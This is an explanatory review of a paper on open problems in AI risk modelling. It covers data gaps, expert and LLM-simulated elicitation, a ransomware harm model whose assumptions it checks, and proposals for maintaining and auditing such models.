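*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Its authors include Wisakanto and several people who work at SaferAI, so it is a candid account by people who build these models, not an outside review. The paper uses the AI system as its unit of analysis, which fits its view that capabilities are sources of risk that cause harm only in combination with attackers' behaviour and weaknesses in the world.

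The workshop participants saw problems with every kind of data. Benchmarks show that a capability exists but not how often people will use it or what damage would follow. Incidents are selectively reported, and public lists of software vulnerabilities don't usually record whether AI played a part. A baseline without AI will also become harder to find as attackers begin to use AI routinely. Researchers may then have to recruit people and compare their performance with and without AI.

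Analysts fill the gaps with expert judgement, but few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed. One of the nine gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Some workshop participants suggested using forecasters with a proven record instead, though it is unclear whether their skill extends to such technical questions.

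Simulated experts are cheap, but they disagreed with the human experts on important points. Their probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The increase in total risk implied by the human experts' answers was in some cases more than ten times as large. For espionage by states, the simulated experts' answers implied that AI from late 2025 reduced the risk. They expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, but part of the reduction arose because their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the average. Jackson and colleagues add that relying on language models to judge the risks of language models is circular.

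Some links between capability and harm are also weak. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, partly because it includes cryptography puzzles, to predict how much ransom victims would pay, but they acknowledge that the amount probably has little to do with either of their benchmarks. Their low estimate of yearly harm from ransomware with late-2025 AI is $8,803,585.3608, and their high estimate is about $1.75 billion, roughly 200 times as much. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

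### Checking and maintaining the numbers

The main argument for such models is that their explicit assumptions can be checked. Murray and colleagues argue in their method paper that nobody can refute a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage, but a predicted tenfold increase can be compared with later losses. Their ransomware model passes one rough check. If every criminal earned as much as the members of the ten gangs, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, and the analysis firm Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million.

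The published reasoning also contains an inconsistency that a reader can find and correct. Murray and colleagues chose 200 attempts per gang after weighing three estimates: 150 from the time an attack takes, 350 from past successes and 400 from the income a gang would need. The last two are based on a 10 per cent success rate, but the finished model uses 6.4 per cent. At the lower rate, a gang would need about 550 attempts to match its past successes and 625 to earn the same income, both above the model's high estimate of 500. Using 550 would increase the yearly harm from $102 million to about $280 million. That total is not necessarily right, because the estimate based on working time would stay at 150, but the three estimates are further apart than the published figures, which a verbal rating of "moderate risk" would have hidden.

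Finding mistakes in a risk model's reasoning is easier than showing that its result is correct. The catastrophes that some models describe have not happened, so there are no outcomes to compare those models' results with. The workshop participants proposed testing parts of a model instead, for example with trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers. They also favoured building several models on different assumptions. Two models might disagree about the total risk but agree on which defence would reduce it most. That agreement could be enough to choose a defence, but not to show that the risk is below a legal limit, particularly since a model that covers only some scenarios tends to underestimate the total.

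Some participants wanted AI developers to produce and maintain at least the basic version of the models, with outside evaluators testing it against independent information. The paper warns against letting an organisation audit a developer to which it sells services. Participants also discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that could compare models from different groups, though governments and companies might press it to understate the risks. They suggested sharing information about incidents through a neutral organisation similar to NASA's aviation safety reporting system, with legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before fixing it.

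Participants thought updates should be made when a major new AI model or a new type of attack appears, not only on a fixed schedule, but they doubted that the field has the resources to keep up. In the ransomware model, a user can select harder tests to represent a newer AI model, but the figures for gangs, ransoms and defences would still come mostly from 2023 to 2025.
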